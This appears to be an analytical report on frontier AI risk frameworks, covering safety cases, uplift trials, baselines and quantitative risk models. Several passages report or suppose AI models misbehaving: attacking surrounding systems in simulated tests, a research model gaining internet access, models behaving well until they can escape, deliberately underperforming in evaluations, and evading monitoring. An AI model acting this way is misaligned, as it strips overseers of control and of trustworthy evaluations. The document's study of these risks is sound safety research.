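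The designation required OpenAI to consider two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious user could direct it, or the model could take unauthorised action by itself, including during development. To test the second possibility, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat the July incident, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

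OpenAI has since turned to safety cases, which Google already requires before it releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a case for releasing a model would not automatically cover training it. In late September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

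A safety case requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas a list of thresholds lets it go ahead if it finds none of the dangers on the list. A critic can therefore object that a safety case ignores unknown dangers. The developer can answer this objection more easily if it relies on barriers that work against many dangers. For example, a training run with no internet connection is safer whether the model tries to steal data, copy itself or cheat on a test.

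Barriers also have unknown flaws. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

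OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework. It was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September, and on 10 November the latest posts on its *Safety* news page did not include one. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

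### How developers search for unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

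Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
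| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. The study found that their frameworks tended to focus on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, without a process for detecting new threats. The criterion calls for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without working from a fixed list.

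Companies may run such searches despite the low scores, because the researchers graded written commitments rather than practice. The researchers also acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement, and several companies have revised their frameworks since. But when a release date approaches, a company can easily cancel a search it has not promised to do, and outsiders would not know.

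### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the problem is bigger than a few missing procedures. They wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views are their own. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a developer needs to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines it cannot yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempt the first task, some make progress on the second, and almost none address the third.

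Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list individual risks without estimating the total. They want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, to detect one, or to provide adequate safeguards. They say it should then stop if the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They think companies avoid such estimates because honest figures would make further development look reckless.

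Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy. In it, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations posed substantial risk, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small.

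This criticism is sound, but some of Collman and colleagues' evidence is out of date. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, including the first version of OpenAI's. Anthropic's Risk Reports now assess overall risk, and several companies have expanded their lists. It is also unclear how much a numerical estimate would help. NASA can draw on long experience with engines and valves, whereas an AI company's figure for unknown dangers would be closer to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but prefer a guess that people can criticise and update to an unstated assumption that the risk is negligible.

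A developer could do slightly better than guess by adapting a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams independently write threat scenarios. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams have found 50 different scenarios between them, so they have probably missed about ten. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams would miss the strangest scenarios. The estimate also doesn't account for how bad each scenario is. Even so, a company whose two teams produced almost entirely different lists would have good reason to distrust both lists.

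### Can repeated searches fill the gaps?

Developers can reply that a list does not have to be complete if they keep revising it. Meta repeats its threat modelling periodically and looks for new outcomes in incidents and near misses. OpenAI turned an unforeseen incident into a new propensity test within weeks. Mowshowitz objects to defending only against dangers that a company can describe in detail, but this objection has less force against a developer that keeps searching for new ones.

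Open-ended testing can also find problems that no workshop would. ExploitGym unintentionally served as such a test when it gave thousands of persistent agents impossible tasks and revealed how they would behave. Deliberate versions could use simulated companies instead of real ones. Outsiders may notice other problems because their assumptions differ from those of the developer's staff. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

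These methods work best for dangers that first appear in a mild form. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had at least three warnings before the breach, and even the breach did limited damage. A developer may get no such warning if a model behaves well until it can escape for good, or if one person uses a model to release a pathogen. Repeated searches also depend on people acting on the findings, which OpenAI's staff did not do adequately in May or June.

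Regular threat modelling and open-ended tests therefore answer the complaint about fixed lists well, but they do not meet the demand for an estimate of what remains unknown. Until developers can provide that estimate, they have good reason to pair their lists with rules that apply by default, such as monitoring every capable agent that uses tools and stopping any run whose behaviour they cannot explain.

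## Which approach gives thresholds that can be measured

General capabilities are easier to measure than threat scenarios. Evaluators can measure how autonomous a model is by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. To find out whether it would help amateurs grow a pathogen, they have to compare how far the amateurs would get with the model and without it. But this comparison gives a developer much more information about the danger than a count of completed tasks does.

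Neither approach has produced many thresholds that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining acceptable risk in verifiable terms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the industry's cyber thresholds and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". One exception is a threshold the developer Magic set at a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure.

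### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Without the model-only condition, researchers cannot tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

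Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

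We can conclude little from these percentages because so few people finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or slightly hindered people. Participants with models did get further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

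A study of tasks done on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using models of about the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so uplift could rise as people learn to use models better, even if the models stay the same.

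A threshold of "doubles a novice's chance of success" would probably be crossed in the computer study but not in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different settings and recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. A state programme may gain proportionally less than an amateur, but even a modest gain could matter more because the programme has specialists and equipment.

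*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the laboratory participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This may explain part of the gap, along with the difficulty of learning practical laboratory skill from text. Models released in 2026 are more accurate, so the trial may already understate the help a novice could get.

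Even an up-to-date uplift figure is not an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial's tasks do not cover most of the obstacles to an attack.

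### Which baseline to use

The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models instead. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a piece of training software as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. These baselines answer different questions:

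| Baseline | What it can tell a developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much more people can do with AI than without any | The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues |
| Existing AI | How much this model adds to what people already have | The comparison of two models by METR |
| Human experts | Whether a novice with a model could replace a scarce specialist | The expert scores used by Zhang and colleagues |

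Marginal risk is the increase in risk over a chosen baseline. Using existing AI as the baseline makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for open-weight models, but point out that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

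Risk creep sets in when companies use this baseline repeatedly. Imagine that 2% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and that companies release any model that raises the success rate by no more than half compared with the best model available. Five models in a row each raise it by 40%:

2% × 1.4⁵ ≈ 10.8%

Every model passes, yet novices are now more than five times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. The increases also grow in absolute terms, from 0.8 percentage points for the first model to about 3.1 for the fifth.

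Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this practice a "slippery slope" and warn that it could easily make total risk grow exponentially. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally favour marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also worry about companies counting the models they expect from competitors when calculating marginal risk, because each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that others will.

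A fixed baseline prevents this creep but gets harder to recreate over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models on the network, and Zhang and colleagues had to keep their control group away from the AI summaries in Google's search results. A developer could report results against both baselines, using the fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous and the current one to show what withholding the model would achieve.

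### The trouble with "uniquely enable"

Jackson and colleagues object that most frameworks measure how far a model "uniquely" enables harm compared with the current state of the art, which can gradually normalise intolerable risks. This criticism is too sweeping, since OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the tools of around 2021 as its baseline and Meta's current framework excludes general-purpose AI from its baseline. But "uniquely" causes another problem even when the baseline is fixed.

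Under the first version of Meta's framework, a model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, and "critical" if it uniquely enabled one. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $60,000 to $50,000, it uniquely enables the attack for a group with $55,000, which could not afford it before, even though the saving looks like uplift. The same argument applies to any saving on an attack that is already possible, which would leave almost nothing in the "high" category.

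Meta's first cyber scenarios required an attack to cost "significantly less" than similar services on the black market, so assessors could have put the same model at either level. Meta could avoid this by fixing the attacker's budget before testing. If the scenario specified a group with $40,000, the model would give uplift, but the group still couldn't afford the attack. The newer wording, "substantially contribute", mostly avoids this problem but leaves assessors to decide how much help is substantial.

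### Scores that lose their meaning

A developer that tracks general capabilities avoids arguments about budgets and attackers, but its tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench hacking challenges in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached 97% in 2026, although Meta's scoring is more lenient. When a model scores that high, a developer can tell that it has passed any lower threshold, but not by how much.

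A precise score can also fail to show how much harm a model could cause. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's August 2025 framework required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are among the clearest thresholds any company has published. But xAI did not connect them to particular threat scenarios, so readers cannot tell how much more dangerous a model that answered 2 in 20 would be.

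In biology, the gap can be wide. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A developer relying on that score alone might have expected novices with such a model to do very well in the laboratory that summer. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

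In February 2026, Anthropic said its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

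Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The ambiguity did more damage outside the company, because Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic admitted the difficulty while loosening its own commitments, so it had a reason to stress it, but the laboratory evidence supports its account. Anthropic could not quickly test the scenario described in its biological threshold, and the quick tests it had could not settle whether that scenario was realistic.

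### How to build a quantitative risk model

Quantitative risk modelling is an attempt to connect test scores to harm with explicit estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The method has six steps:

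1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI's examples range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, using incident reports and other historical data.
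4. Choose a benchmark relevant to each quantity, such as BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers, and then revise them.
6. Combine the answers by repeatedly drawing values from the experts' ranges, which produces a range for the total damage.

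SaferAI also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention. It secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

SaferAI and Jackson et al. both use Bayesian networks. Each node in these diagrams represents something uncertain, such as whether a model can write expert-level malware, and arrows show which nodes influence which others. When evaluators enter a new test result, the network recalculates the probabilities that depend on it.

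### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A criminal group wants to shut down a regional water company and must succeed at four steps. The probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the office network | 20% | 30% |
| Gain administrator control | 10% | 20% |
| Reach the pumping systems unnoticed | 10% | 25% |
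| Cause a lasting shutdown | 20% | 20% |
| **All four** | **0.04%** | **0.3%** |

The model makes an attempt 7.5 times as likely to succeed. It may also attract more attackers and let each one work faster. If 50 groups each make four attempts a year without the model, 60 groups each make five with it, and a successful attack costs $20 million, the expected annual damage is:

- without the model: 200 × 0.0004 × $20 million = $1.6 million
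- with the model: 300 × 0.003 × $20 million = $18 million

A developer could compare the increase of $16.4 million with a limit set in advance.

Now evaluators test the model's stealth. The experts' 25% for the third step was an average, because they thought there was an even chance that the model could evade ordinary monitoring. If it could, they put the step at 40%, and if not, at 10%. A model with this skill passes the test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the skill becomes

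(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The probability of the third step rises to 34%, and the expected damage rises to about $24.5 million. If the model fails the test, the expected damage falls to about $11.5 million.

The method's weakness is that errors multiply. If the experts' original estimates with the model were three times too low at each of the four steps, the true chance of success would be 3⁴ = 81 times higher, or 24.3% instead of 0.3%, and the expected damage would be almost $1.5 billion. If the estimates were all three times too high, the expected damage would be about $0.2 million. A limit of $50 million lies well inside that range, so the estimates would not be enough to decide whether to release the model.

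Evaluators have good reason to expect errors in the same direction, which add up instead of partly cancelling. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, for example, evaluators will underestimate every step that depends on its skill. Murray and colleagues expect that if their networks explicitly included this possibility, the uncertainty it added would outweigh every other.

### Can the models include indirect routes?

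A Bayesian network can have one node that influences many scenarios, much like a risk factor. Jackson and colleagues include the persuasiveness of a model's output among their possible variables, and suggest an arrow from a model's autonomy to how widely attackers can use it. In the invented example, a more persuasive model might trick more employees into revealing passwords. If this raised the probability of the first step from 30% to 45%, the expected damage would rise by half, and a similar change would affect every other scenario that starts with a deceived employee.

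AI research acceleration would need a different kind of node, because it affects how soon attackers get a better model. If the expected damage is $18 million with today's model and $100 million with the next one, a 20% chance that the next one arrives in time to affect the whole year makes the overall expected damage $34.4 million. If faster research raised that chance to 60%, the overall figure would be $67.2 million. The same node could be used in risk models of biological attacks.

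This would give a developer a reason for choosing one acceleration threshold over another, but it leaves out the most worrying possibility, that better models will speed up the research that produces still better models. A Bayesian network cannot represent this feedback directly because its arrows cannot form a loop. Modellers would need to link copies of the network for successive periods, and SaferAI's network covers a single year.

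Slow political persuasion is harder still. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but make no claim about diffuse harms that build up over time through a series of effects. A network could model persuasion as a step in a fraud. But experts would have to estimate a chain of decisions with few useful precedents to trace persuasion from millions of conversations to a government's mishandling of an epidemic.

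### Are rough numbers better than none?

Sceptics first question the evidence, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who assessed one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI used AI models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the models' estimates.

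Some results were also odd. In the espionage scenario, current AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data justified. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A company might be less careful and present a convenient estimate as a measurement. Even with a reliable estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk society should accept.

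The modellers reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. A company that sets a qualitative threshold has to make the same judgements about attackers and defences, but can leave them unstated. In the water company example, a critic could accept three of the steps and dispute the 25% for stealth. Some errors also don't change the comparison between "with" and "without". If experts overestimated the final step by the same factor in both columns, they would still estimate that the model makes success 7.5 times as likely.

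Numerical predictions can also be publicly shown to be wrong. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will increase substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If the attacks do not increase, SaferAI will have to revise its model, whereas almost any outcome would be consistent with a prediction of "meaningful uplift". Until such predictions have a track record, developers have better grounds for using these risk models to choose tests and defences than to decide whether to release an AI model.
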